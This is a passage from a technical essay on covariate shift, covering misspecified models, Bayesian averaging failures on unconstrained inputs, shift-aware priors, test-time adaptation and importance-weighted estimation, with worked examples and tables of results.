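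The trace can also depend on the unknown parameter. Suppose a logistic regression has one slope and no intercept, and all source inputs equal 1 while all target inputs equal 2. The trace is 4 if the true slope is 0 and about 2.1 if it is 1. For such cases, Yano and Komaki propose a prior that concentrates, as n grows, on the parameter value where the trace is largest, which evens out the risk. In this example, source and target share no inputs, so the density ratio is useless, but the target loss still falls in proportion to 1/n because the model assumes the same slope for both inputs.

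### The Gaussian pair in both directions

Suppose the model is a straight line with an intercept, y = a + bx, with noise variance 1 and source inputs of mean 0 and variance 4. The variance of the fitted line at x is then (1 + x²/4)/n, which is smallest at the centre of the source data. The trace is the average of 1 + x²/4 over the target inputs. For a target with mean 1 and variance 1, x² averages 2, so the trace is 1.5. With no shift, x² averages 4 and the trace is 2. The shifted target is easier to predict than the source because its inputs lie closer on average to the source's centre.

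With the roles swapped, the variance of the fitted line is (1 + (x − 1)²)/n. Over target inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 4, (x − 1)² averages 5, so the trace is 6. The density ratio is now unbounded, and it is already about 480 at x = −3, only one and a half target standard deviations from the target mean. But the expected target loss is finite and only three times what it would be without a shift. With 1,000 examples, K¹ is about 0.00075 from wide to narrow, 0.001 with no shift, and 0.003 from narrow to wide.

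### A straight line through a curve

All of this assumed that the true relation is a straight line. Suppose instead that it is y = x² plus noise of variance 1, and that we keep the straight-line model. On the wide source, x and x² are uncorrelated and x² averages 4, so the best line is flat, y = 4. On the narrow target, the best line is y = 2x.

| Line | Mean squared distance from x², source | Mean squared distance from x², target |
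|---|---|---|
| y = 4 (best on source) | 32 | 10 |
| y = 2x (best on target) | 64 | 2 |

With noise of variance 1, the KL loss is half the squared distance, so the flat line has K⁰ = 16 and K¹ = 5, and y = 2x has K⁰ = 32 and K¹ = 1.

The posterior concentrates on the flat line, y = 4. For any two settings w and w′, each source example changes the log of their posterior odds by log p(y|x, w) − log p(y|x, w′), which averages K⁰(w′) − K⁰(w) over source data. In this example, each data point adds 16 on average to the log odds in favour of y = 4 over y = 2x. After 10,000 examples, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.01 for the intercept and 0.005 for the slope, so y = 2x is about 400 standard deviations away in both. Bayesian averaging doesn't help, because nearly all the posterior mass is on lines close to y = 4, and more source data only strengthens the evidence against the better line.

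An analyst doing ordinary monitoring would compare the flat line's error on the source and the target, find it lower on the target, and conclude that the model had transferred well. But the flat line's target error is five times that of the best line. The analyst would find this gap only by refitting on the target or weighting the source data towards it.

Shimodaira pointed out in 2000 that maximum likelihood converges to the parameter setting closest to the truth on the source inputs, which may not be the closest on the target inputs if the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues proved that when the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong setting, while the weighted version converges to the right one. Hansen noted that such a shift is a covariate shift for the true function but a broader dataset shift for the linear model, because the best-fitting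 line changes even though p(y|x) does not.

### Should the modeller change the model or the weights?

Storkey's position suggests changing the model, and in this example that works. With an x² term the model is well-specified, and the target loss falls towards zero as n grows. The trace shows the price of the extra terms for the Gaussian pair:

| Model | Wide source, narrow target | No shift | Narrow source, wide target |
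|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Quadratic | 1.8 | 3 | 38 |
| Cubic | 2.1 | 4 | 263 |

A more flexible model adds very little error when the source is wide and the target is narrow, but the added error grows quickly in the opposite case, because small errors in the higher coefficients become large prediction errors far from the source data. A slightly wrong model can then predict better. For example, if the truth were y = cx² and the source had 1,000 examples, the straight line would predict the wide target better than the quadratic as long as c was below roughly 0.02.

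Other contributors to the 2009 book raised similar practical objections. Masashi Sugiyama pointed out that very complex models have high variance, so a modeller has to choose a level of complexity by comparing candidates, some of them misspecified. Source error is a biased basis for that comparison. In the example, y = 4 has a lower source error than y = 2x (32 against 64) but a higher target error (10 against 2). A modeller may therefore need the density ratio to choose a model, even if the chosen model is well specified.

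In the same discussion, Shimodaira agreed that covariate shift does not matter for estimation when the model is correctly specified, but said that good models with a modest number of parameters are hard to find outside very simple applications. In molecular evolution, Shimodaira's field by then, DNA data were accumulating faster than researchers could improve their models. Arthur Gretton's experience was closer to Storkey's view. With plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighted and unweighted fits differed little, and the weighted fit was not always better. Weighting helped more when the modeller had deliberately chosen a simple model, as brain-imaging researchers do when they use linear classifiers.

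I think Storkey's argument is correct about what a Bayesian should conclude from a model that contains the truth. A modeller cannot use it to determine whether their own model does, which is usually the harder problem.

### Flexible models and large networks

Nonparametric methods can be misspecified even though their flexibility grows with the data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for kernel ridge regression, which fits a function from a chosen space and penalises complicated ones. Depending on the kernel, the space may contain only straight lines or a very rich set of smooth functions. The paper proves that the unweighted fit converges to the function in the space that is closest to the truth on the source inputs, while the fit with density-ratio weights converges to the closest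 function on the target inputs. If the space contains the truth, both fits converge to it.

Even a rich function space can be misspecified. The true function may have jumps when every function in the space is smooth, or be unbounded when every function in the space is bounded. How much this matters depends on the kernel. Some kernels, such as the Gaussian, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range arbitrarily well. With such a kernel, if the true function is continuous and the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted fit can still converge to the true function, and the practical question is how fast.

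A nonparametric model that contains the truth may still need weighting under covariate shift. Ge and colleagues describe a result by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright on kernel ridge regression when the true function lies in the kernel's function space. The unweighted method is about as good as any if the density ratio is bounded, but it can be worse than a weighted one if the ratio is unbounded. The guarantee that holds without any bound on the ratio applies to models with a fixed number of parameters and enough data to determine them.

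Shai Ben-David's comments in the 2009 book suggest why a flexible model isn't enough for transfer. If the model allows every possible labelling, one fixed function could produce a source sample in which every label is 1 and a target sample in which every label is 0, with no conditional shift. Such a model contains the true function, but what it learns in one region gives no information about another. Transfer depends on the restrictions a model places on p(y|x), and those restrictions can also make it misspecified.

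Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern networks are expressive enough to count as "approximately" well-specified, but they do not measure this. Their theorem also requires the loss to have a single minimum and the Fisher information to be invertible. A network with more parameters than examples usually meets neither condition, because many parameter settings fit the source data equally well. Ge and colleagues list both problems as open. The input density cancels from the posterior for a network of any size, but this does not guarantee accuracy where the source data leave the weights undetermined.

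Experiments on importance weighting provide indirect evidence. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, who found that weighting altered a deep classifier early in training but that the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and reports that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect. The networks in that small study generalised poorly with or without a shift, so it is weak evidence about networks that generalise well.

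The fading can be explained without assuming that large networks are well-specified. Once a network fits every training example almost perfectly, each example's loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by a weight changes little. A near-perfect fit shows that the network can reproduce the training labels, but not that it has learned the true p(y|x). A network that memorised which patients came back would give each patient a probability near 0 or 1, even though the true rates are 10% and 20%.

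Correction clearly helps when researchers deliberately misspecify the model. *TILT* (2026) tested a method that tilts the source loss towards the target, using a straight line on a nonlinear problem and, in higher dimensions, a neural predictor too limited to represent the true function. The gains were clearest at the largest shifts. These experiments measure how much harm misspecification does, but not how often it affects large pretrained networks. The earlier census example, where reweighting also helped, is closer to ordinary practice and suggests that standard models on tabular data can behave like misspecified ones.

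An analyst may not have to decide in advance how much to weight the source data. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit several regressions with different degrees of weighting and use the data to determine how to combine them. If the linear model is correct, the combination concentrates near the unweighted fit as the sample grows, provided that a penalty in the method grows too. If the model is misspecified, the combination becomes as good as the best available mixture. Comparing the weighted and unweighted fits also gives a rough check for misspecification that needs only source labels and target inputs, because the two should agree up to sampling noise when the model is well specified. For the line fitted to x², they approach y = 2x and y = 4, a difference that would be hard to miss.

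## Bayesian averaging on inputs that the source data did not constrain

The straight line in the previous section failed because its posterior concentrated on the wrong setting, but a posterior can also fail by not concentrating. If the source data carry no information about a weight, its posterior stays as wide as its prior, and random draws from that prior affect the predictions on any target input for which the weight matters. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens to neural networks on ordinary images, and that Bayesian averaging can then do much worse than classical training. Covariate shift leaves the posterior unchanged here too, but its predictions on target inputs can still be poor.

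### A pixel that is always black

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has black corners in every image, so a corner pixel x always has the value 0. Each hidden unit in a network's first layer computes z = a + wx, where w is the weight on that pixel and a is the contribution of everything else. Let w have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance α², independent of all the other weights θ. Since x is 0 in every source image, the likelihood depends only on θ, and

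p(w, θ|D) = [p(D|θ) p(θ) / Z] × p(w).

The posterior for w is therefore its prior, however many images the source has. If x = 1 in the target, perhaps because of sensor noise, each posterior sample adds its own random number, with standard deviation α, to z.

Classical training looks for the weights with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It usually uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The only term in the log posterior that contains w is −w²/(2α²), which is largest at w = 0. No gradient from the data opposes the shrinkage, so w decays to zero and the corner has no effect on the network's output in the target either. With 100 such pixels, all equal to 1 in the target, and α² = 0.01, the pixels add nothing to z in the MAP network, while in posterior samples they add a random amount with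 standard deviation 1.

Black pixels are a special case. If two pixels always have the same value, the source data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Izmailov and colleagues proved the general result for independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. Whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the source, the posterior for the matching combination of first-layer weights (and the unit's bias, if the constant is not zero) equals its prior. The proof rotates the input axes until the constant sum becomes a single feature. The rotation leaves the prior unchanged, so the argument for black pixels applies. In a convolutional layer, which applies one small filter across the whole image, the same holds for constant sums within the patches the filter covers.

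The trace formula from the previous section does not apply here because the source Fisher information is zero in the unconstrained direction and so has no inverse. Importance weighting can't help either, because no source image has x = 1.

### Where the averaged prediction goes wrong

In linear regression, Bayesian averaging gives the same mean prediction as MAP. If y = a + wx plus noise of variance 1, both predict a mean of a at x = 1, but averaging increases the predictive variance from 1 to 1 + α². If the pixel is irrelevant and α = 1, the extra variance adds a KL loss of ½(log 2 + ½ − 1), about 0.10.

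Hidden units change this. A common type, the ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaged over w, its output is a Φ(a/α) + α φ(a/α), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. For α = 1 this gives:

| Input from the other pixels, a | MAP output | Average output over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 |

The random numbers average to zero before the unit, but they raise its output on average. The next layer multiplies these upward shifts by its own weights and adds them up, which moves the network's output in a direction unrelated to the digit. Izmailov and colleagues also show that as x becomes very large, the class a posterior sample predicts stops depending on the rest of the image, as long as one class clearly leads.

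The softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities, adds a milder effect. In a two-class model with no hidden layer, log odds of 2 mean a probability of 88%. Averaging over random weights that add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log odds lowers this to 84%, and a standard deviation of 10 lowers it to 58%. The leading class stays the same, so averaging lowers this model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

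### What the experiments found

Testing this requires samples from the true posterior, which take a great deal of computation to get. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces them by simulating a particle that slides over the posterior surface. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) ran HMC on the full training set with 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. With a 20-layer image network, HMC beat the MAP solution by more than 5 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but on the most heavily pixelated versions it got 44% right, against 69% for MAP.

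Izmailov and colleagues then used smaller networks to compare many shifts and priors. They kept 90 HMC samples per network and compared them with MAP solutions and with deep ensembles, which average ten separately trained MAP networks. The table gives accuracy in percent for a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers. The "mean-field" column gives results for an approximation to the posterior that takes less computation than HMC.

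| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The three networks are almost equally accurate on clean images, so nobody could have predicted HMC's drop in accuracy under corruption from source accuracy alone. The drop is largest for noise and brightness changes, and much smaller for blur and rescaling. Noise adds variation in every direction, including those along which the source data were constant.

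A more direct test of the explanation added noise only along chosen directions. HMC and MAP degraded about equally when the noise followed the 50 directions in which the training images vary most. When it followed the 50 directions of least variation, HMC degraded and MAP barely changed. Very small training sets gave a similar result because they leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 images, MAP scored 66.4% on ordinary test digits and HMC scored 53.4%, but they were level by 1,000 images.

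A CIFAR-10 network tested on STL-10, a different photograph collection, did better with HMC than with MAP, but worse than a deep ensemble. The HMC experiments that isolate the mechanism used small networks and simple images because HMC takes a lot of compute.

### Why cheaper posteriors suffer less

Approximate Bayesian methods had performed well under covariate shift before these results, partly because their errors in approximating the posterior help. A deep ensemble averages MAP solutions, each with near-zero weights in the unconstrained directions. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the last steps of ordinary training, starts from weights that weight decay has already shrunk. Dropout, which switches off random units, also works on a network close to the MAP solution.

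Mean-field variational inference, which fits a Gaussian with independent weights, is a less obvious case. Take the two pixels that are always equal, and suppose the posterior precision (one over the variance) is 10,000 for the sum of their weights and 100 for the difference, both scaled to unit length. The best independent fit gives each weight the average of the two precisions, 5,050, and so a standard deviation of 0.014 in every direction. The true standard deviation along the difference is 0.1, about seven times larger, so the approximation adds correspondingly less noise when the two pixels stop agreeing. It has no such advantage with an always-black pixel, because the true posterior for that pixel's weight is already independent of the others and the fit reproduces it.

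### Is the prior to blame?

A Bayesian can reply that the posterior is right for its prior, so the fault lies in the prior. This is mathematically correct. In the linear regression with α = 1, suppose the pixel's true weight is drawn from the prior. Averaged over such draws, the KL loss in the target is ½ log 2, about 0.35, for the Bayesian prediction and 0.5 for MAP. MAP has the lower loss only when the true weight is below about 0.62 in absolute value. More generally, if the true parameters are drawn from the prior, no prediction has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive. But a prior with equal variances assumes that a corner pixel matters as much to a digit's identity as a central one, which nobody believes.

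Switching to another standard prior does not solve the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tried Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and other families at several scales on MNIST, and none matched MAP across the corruptions. Their EmpCov prior did help. It gives the first-layer weights a covariance of αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the source inputs, α is now a scale factor and ε is a small constant. Directions in which the inputs vary get a wide prior, and directions in which they are constant get variance ε. With ε = 0.0001, the 100 corner pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

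On a convolutional MNIST network, EmpCov raised HMC accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It did little for brightness and fog, which shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to the filter's output, so the researchers designed a second prior that keeps that sum near zero. This prior brought large gains on both corruptions. The need for a new prior suggests that the reply, though right, leaves most of the problem unsolved.

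The source data can't do that work either. For the black pixel,

Z = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ × ∫ p(w) dw,

and the second integral is 1 whatever the prior on w. Every choice of that prior gives the same marginal likelihood, the same free energy and the same source predictions. The 512-chip study found that performance was robust to the scale of the prior, which is reassuring for use on the source but means that good source results are weak evidence for any particular prior.

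EmpCov therefore assumes that directions which hardly vary in the source are irrelevant to the outcome in the target. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that an older proposal, Zellner's g-prior, does the opposite and gives those directions the widest prior. They suspect that the g-prior suits data whose informative features have very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images.

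The assumption can fail in two ways. If no patient at the source hospital was on dialysis, the source data do not constrain the weight on a dialysis indicator, and a model that sets that weight to zero will treat the first dialysis patient at the target like any other patient. A wide posterior is better in that case. A feature can also vary a lot in the source without being reliable. In a version of MNIST where ten added pixels revealed the label during training but not at test time, the fully connected network scored 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian prior and 87.0% with EmpCov.

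### Letting the target inputs change the prior or the network

All of these priors are fixed before any target input arrives. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on the target input x* as well as on the source inputs. For a yes/no outcome their prior is proportional to

∏ᵢ p(0|xᵢ, θ) p(1|xᵢ, θ) × p(0|x*, θ) p(1|x*, θ).

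This amounts to adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" at every input. For the black pixel in a classifier with no hidden layer, only the last two factors contain w. Given a, they make the distribution of the log odds a + w symmetric around zero, so the averaged prediction for a target image with x = 1 is exactly 50%, whatever the rest of the image shows. This is cautious if the pixel might matter, but if it doesn't, the prediction needlessly ignores the evidence in the rest of the image.

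The imaginary examples also affect predictions on familiar inputs. Suppose a model has a single readmission rate and 12 of 100 patients were readmitted. Adding 200 imaginary examples, half of them readmissions, raises the most probable rate from 12% to 37%. The practical method, VIDS, fits only a Gaussian approximation over the network's last layer, so its behaviour may be less extreme.

VIDS learns its approximation from small random subsamples of the source, which differ from one another enough to imitate shifts. The main theoretical result for these subsamples assumes that target inputs fall within the range of the source, so it does not cover the black pixel. VIDS was the most accurate of four methods in all six tests, three on image corruptions and three on shifts in the attributes of celebrity photographs. The other three methods estimate uncertainty from the distance to the training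 data. The shifts were partial, because a tenth of each training set came from the condition that dominated the test set. The comparison did not include HMC or EmpCov.

Wang and Aitchison change the network's activations and keep the posterior as it is. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of unlabelled target images and, at each layer, transforms the activations so that their mean and spatial covariance match those of the source. This removes variation in any direction that was constant in the source, so the random weights along that direction no longer add noise to the predictions. The transformation leaves source activations unchanged, which let them reuse existing HMC samples. At the strongest CIFAR-10 corruption level, accuracy rose by 24.6% for HMC and 12.4% for ensembles. HMC's larger gain makes sense, since it had more of this noise to remove.

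### Updating the posterior without labels

Test-time adaptation goes further and updates the weights on unlabelled target inputs. Those inputs can affect the posterior only if the model ties p(y|x) to p(x). Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, link the two by assuming that most inputs have one clear label. Their log posterior, up to a constant, is

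log q(θ) − (c/m) Σⱼ H(Y|x̃ⱼ, θ),

where q approximates the source posterior, the x̃ⱼ are m target inputs, c is a strength the user sets, and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model is undecided. Their method, BACS, trains ten networks, maximises this expression for each and averages the predictions.

| Accuracy in percent | CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | ImageNet, all corruptions | ImageNet, artistic renditions |
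|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no adaptation | 59.9 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Ten networks, normalisation recomputed on target | 86.0 | 58.3 | 42.8 |
| Ten networks, entropy only (TENT) | 87.3 | 62.4 | 45.8 |
| BACS | 87.8 | 63.0 | 47.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from steps that do not use q. The posterior term adds between 0.5 and 1.6 points over TENT, an earlier method that minimises entropy but adjusts only a few normalisation parameters. The term matters more for preventing failure. When Zhou and Levine adapted whole networks without it, accuracy fell close to zero on many ImageNet corruptions. The term can also limit adaptation, which worked better without it under the large shift from house numbers to handwritten digits.

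The assumption of clear labels suits photographs of cars and birds but not readmission, where the true chance is 10% or 20% and a model that minimises entropy will drift towards predicting 0% for everyone.

*A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) gives a more general scheme that treats the weights as drifting over time. It starts from the source posterior, widens it before each new batch, and then multiplies it by exp(−β × loss), with a label-free loss such as entropy in place of a likelihood. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its average accuracy was 82%, compared with 56% without adaptation and 80% for TENT. But the version that achieved this keeps only a point estimate and discards the uncertainty from earlier steps, so the gain is not evidence for carrying a full posterior from batch to batch.

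*Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The method updates the numerical representation of each class and the class probabilities attached to it as unlabelled images arrive.

Whether any such update helps depends on what caused the shift, which may not be identifiable from the inputs alone. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse two equally common classes whose inputs are Gaussian with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, so the best threshold is 0 and the error is 2.3%. Suppose the target inputs average 1 instead of 0. If every input moved up by 1, the old threshold gives an error of 8.0%, and moving the threshold to the new mean restores 2.3%. If instead the class means are unchanged but the upper class now makes up 75% of cases, the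 old threshold still gives 2.3%, and moving it to 1 raises the error to 11.9% because the best threshold is now slightly below 0.

A full histogram of target inputs would distinguish these two cases, but the average alone does not. Even when the inputs have shifted, adapting to a small batch is also risky because the estimated mean is noisy. Adaptation helps only when the shift exceeds roughly √5/√n for a batch of n inputs, which is 0.45 for 25 inputs and 0.22 for 100.

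## What a known density ratio guarantees and what weighting costs

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled target inputs to change the model. Under covariate shift, an analyst can instead use these inputs to estimate the density ratio, then use the ratio to estimate the target loss from source labels and refit the model for the target. This correction matters most for misspecified models, since a well-specified model with enough data usually doesn't need it. Suppose first that the analyst knows the ratio exactly.

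### From source loss to target loss

Write ρ(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) for the density ratio and k(x) for the KL divergence between the true p(y|x) and the model's at input x. Under covariate shift, k is the same function in source and target, so

K¹ = ∫ p₁(x) k(x) dx = ∫ p₀(x) ρ(x) k(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the source average of ρ(x)k(x). The identity holds for any loss, provided the source density is positive wherever the target density is. Since ρ(x) is never more than M, it follows that

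K¹ ≤ M × K⁰.

For the two hospitals with different age mixes, M is 3 and the crude model's K⁰ is 0.0068, so K¹ can be at most 0.0203. Its actual value is 0.0163. K¹ would equal the bound only if all the loss came from older patients, where the ratio is 3.

The bound needs k(x) to be non-negative, because replacing ρ(x) with the larger number M would lower the product if k(x) were negative. KL divergence is never negative, but the raw log loss can be negative for a continuous outcome, since a density can exceed 1. Suppose a model of length of stay has an average log loss of −1 for younger patients and +1 for older ones. If the source average is −0.6 and M = 3, the bound would be −1.8, but the target average is +0.2.

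For the Gaussian pair (source mean 0 and variance 4, target mean 1 and variance 1),

log ρ(x) = log 2 + x²/8 − (x − 1)²/2,

which is largest at x = 4/3. The general formula for two Gaussians with source variance σ₀² larger than target variance σ₁² is

M = (σ₀/σ₁) × exp[(μ₀ − μ₁)² / (2(σ₀² − σ₁²))],

and here it gives 2 × exp(1/6), about 2.36. No model's target loss can therefore exceed 2.36 times its source loss. The guarantee doesn't identify the better of two models, though. In the earlier example of a straight-line model for y = x², the flat line has the lower K⁰ and so the lower bound, but y = 2x does five times better on the target. This limitation matters again when the bound is used to rank checkpoints.

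### How many examples the weighted data are worth

An average with unequal weights is noisier than an ordinary one. If each of n source values has noise variance σ², their weighted average has variance of about σ²V²/n, where V² is the mean squared weight over the source. The effective sample size is therefore n/V². For the Gaussian pair,

V² = ∫ p₁(x)²/p₀(x) dx = 2 × √(4/7) × exp(1/7) ≈ 1.74,

so 1,000 weighted source examples are worth about 574 unweighted ones, or 57% of their number.

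In the reverse direction, from the narrow distribution to the wide one, M and V² are both infinite. The identity still holds, but it doesn't help with a finite sample. A typical sample of 1,000 source inputs runs from about −2.2 to 4.2, and reweighting those points can't account for the 15% of target inputs that lie outside that range.

M can also be infinite when the shift is very small. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) gives the example of two Gaussians with mean 0, where the source has variance 0.9 and the target has variance 1. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, but V² is only 1.006. For two Gaussians, V² is finite whenever the target variance is less than twice the source variance.

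### Weighted fits and weighted posteriors

Weighted maximum likelihood raises each example's likelihood to the power ρ(xᵢ), so an example with weight 3 counts as three copies. Multiplying by a prior gives a weighted posterior:

p_η(w|D) ∝ p(w) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w)^(ρ(xᵢ)^η).

The exponent η sets how strongly the examples are weighted. With η = 0 the result is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 1 each example has its full weight. Statisticians call the weighted version a quasi-posterior because the weighted product is no longer the probability of the observed data.

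In a source sample, 8 of 80 younger patients and 4 of 20 older ones were readmitted. Weights of 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones give a weighted count of 16 readmissions among 100 patients. For the model with a single readmission rate and a flat prior, the posterior mean is 16.7%, compared with 12.7% without weights. The best single rate for the target is 16%.

However, the weighted posterior is too narrow. Its standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points, as if the data were 100 independent patients. V² is 2 here, so the effective sample size is 50, and the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points over repeated samples. Scaling the weights to add up to 50 gives a posterior standard deviation of 5.2 points, which is much closer to 5.6.

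Flattening the weights with an η between 0 and 1 reduces this noise but adds some bias. The next table shows the trade-off for a straight line fitted to the wide Gaussian source and used on the narrow target. I calculated the figures from the large-sample formulas.

| η | Effective share of the source data | K¹ from 1,000 examples if the line is correct | K¹ from unlimited data if the truth is y = x² |
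|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.00075 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.00102 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.00139 | 1 |

If the linear model is correct, full weighting nearly doubles the loss. If the truth is x², fitting without weights makes the loss five times larger than necessary. Half-strength weighting removes 94% of that avoidable loss and adds less than half the extra noise of full weighting. Weighting can help even when the bias is small. If the truth is y = cx², full weighting gives a lower loss than no weighting once c exceeds about 0.013 with 1,000 examples, or 0.04 with 100.

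Two other remedies are common. Truncation caps every weight at a fixed value, which limits the influence of a few rare inputs. Regularisation keeps the weights and adds a penalty on complicated models.

### Choosing how much to weight

Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable for choosing η because its held-out examples come from the source, so it estimates source loss rather than target loss. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) corrects this by multiplying each held-out loss by its density ratio. The fitted model doesn't depend on the held-out example, so by the identity above, averaging over that example turns the weighted source loss into the target loss. Leaving out one example at a time therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof places no condition on the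 loss, the model or the training method.

They tested the idea by fitting a straight line to a curve, with 150 source inputs of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test error averaged 0.356 with η chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with η chosen by the weighted version. Choosing η with the test data gave 0.069, and noise alone accounts for 0.0625 of each figure. V² is about 15 here, so the effective sample size is only about ten. Weighted cross-validation worked even with so few examples, which is encouraging, though the problem had only one input and a known ratio.

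Cross-validation requires refitting the model many times, which is expensive for a posterior that takes long simulation runs. An information criterion avoids this by scoring the model on the data it has already seen and adding a penalty for the reuse. Shimodaira proposed one for weighted maximum likelihood in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, but the penalty has to be worked out separately for each model. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, replace that algebra with a quantity that comes directly from posterior samples:

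PCIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ) log E[p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w)] + (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ)^(1+η) Var[log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w)].

The expectation and variance are over the weighted posterior. The first sum is the weighted log loss of the posterior predictive, and the second is the penalty. In the penalty, one factor of ρ is the example's weight in the target loss, and ρ^η is its weight in the posterior. When all weights are 1, the formula reduces to the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), a standard estimate of loss on new data from the same distribution.

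Here are the values for the single-rate hospital model, with 100 patients as above and then with 1,000 patients in the same proportions:

| Patients | η | Weighted log loss | Penalty | PCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.012 | 0.457 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.440 | 0.022 | 0.462 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.448 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.440 | 0.002 | 0.442 |

With 100 patients, the criterion is lower without weighting, because weighting adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. With 1,000 patients, it is lower with weighting. A direct calculation of the expected target loss favors the same option in each case, although the two options are nearly equal at 100 patients.

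Iba and Yano prove that the average gap between PCIC and the target loss shrinks faster than 1/n. The result also covers singular models, such as neural networks, whose posteriors don't approach a Gaussian. In their simulations with 50 source points, PCIC stayed close to the real target loss as η changed, but WAIC did not. Both the theorem and the simulations assume a known density ratio.

### Flexible regression with a bounded ratio

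Ma and colleagues studied how much source data a flexible method needs. They analysed kernel ridge regression, in which the penalty grows with the function's norm, a measure of how complicated it is, and assumed that the true function lies in the kernel's function space. A number α describes the space, and a larger α means smoother functions. If the density ratio is at most M, the unweighted method has a mean squared target error of at most a constant times

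(σ² M log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1)),

where σ² is the noise variance. They also proved that no method can do better for every pair of distributions with that M, except by removing the logarithm. In the worst case, then, n source examples do the work of n/M target examples. For the Gaussian pair and α = 1, the worst-case error rises by a factor of 2.36^(2/3), about 1.8.

The analyst needs to know only the density ratio's upper limit M, not its value at each point, to set the strength of the penalty. A larger M calls for a weaker penalty, because a penalty tuned for the source would smooth away too much detail in some regions that matter in the target but have few source examples.

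A closely related method, which minimises the unweighted source error under a hard limit on the function's norm, does not adapt in this way. It is as good as the penalised method when there is no shift, but Ma and colleagues constructed shifted cases with α = 1 in which its error is at least a constant times M³/n², even though the limit equals the norm of the true function. The method picks the allowed function that best fits the source data, and that function can be far from the truth in the target. If M grows like n^(2/3), its error in these cases never goes to zero, while the penalised method's error still falls like n^(−2/9), ignoring logarithms. The failure needs a severe shift, though, because comparing the two rates shows that the constrained method is provably worse only when M is above roughly n^(4/7), which is about 190 for 10,000 examples.

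If the ratio is unbounded but V² is finite, Ma and colleagues weight the source examples and truncate the weights at √(nV²). This gives the same rate with V² in place of M and log³n in place of log n. The method requires the ratio itself, and the result assumes that the basis functions behind the kernel are bounded. For the Gaussian pair with 1,000 examples, the cap would be 42, above the largest weight of 2.36, so truncation would change nothing.

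### What labelled target examples add

M and V² can both be infinite when the source is still useful. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure overlap by comparing how much probability the two distributions put in small balls. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which

source probability of a ball of radius r ≥ C × r^γ × target probability of the same ball,

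for some constant C and for every small ball centred on a target input. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. A larger γ means that the source thins out faster around some target inputs. They showed that γ controls how much target labels help in classification, from very little to a great deal. They also gave a procedure that asks for target labels only when these would help, without knowing γ in advance.

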